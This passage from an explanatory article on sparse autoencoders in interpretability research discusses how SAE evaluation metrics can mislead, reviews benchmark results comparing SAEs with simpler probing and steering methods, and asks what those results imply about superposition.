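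In this study, choosing a design by loss recovered, a standard measure, would clearly have led to the wrong choice. Gated SAEs did better on loss recovered than p-annealing SAEs, another variant of the ReLU design, but p-annealing SAEs covered the properties of the board as well or better. The two designs split in much the same way on SAEBench, where Gated SAEs did better on loss recovered and p-annealing SAEs did better on absorption.

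Even here, a high score can have a trivial cause. SAEs scored 0.52 at the first layer, where the network has computed little about the board, because many pieces were on their starting squares. Excluding those squares reduced the score to 0.01. The test also covers only board properties that people chose in advance. The network might use different ones, so a high score doesn't establish that it has more features than dimensions.

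### Practical tasks

Researchers have also judged SAEs by whether they outperform simpler methods on specific tasks. Shi and colleagues report that Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary logistic regression when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data. The SAE classifiers did worse on average in all four situations, and adding them to the simpler methods didn't consistently help. In the same year, Google DeepMind reported negative results on a safety-related probing task and gave SAE research a lower priority. *AxBench*, a test of steering and concept detection on two Gemma models, found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods on both and that well-written prompts were the most reliable way to steer. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied with *Steering LLMs?*, whose subtitle states that SAEs "can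 outperform simple baselines". With properly selected and labelled latents, they report steering comparable to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute. *Steering LLMs?* is presented as a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*, so it doesn't refute the probing results.

These results matter a great deal for deciding whether to use an SAE, but much less for deciding whether a network uses superposition. Suppose a network stores two features in opposite directions on one line, and the two are never active together. The features outnumber the dimensions, and an SAE may have learned both perfectly. But logistic regression can detect either feature just as well by putting a threshold on the line, so the SAE has no advantage. Conversely, an SAE could be excellent for detecting concepts and steering in a network without superposition, such as the one with 300 perpendicular features in 512 dimensions.
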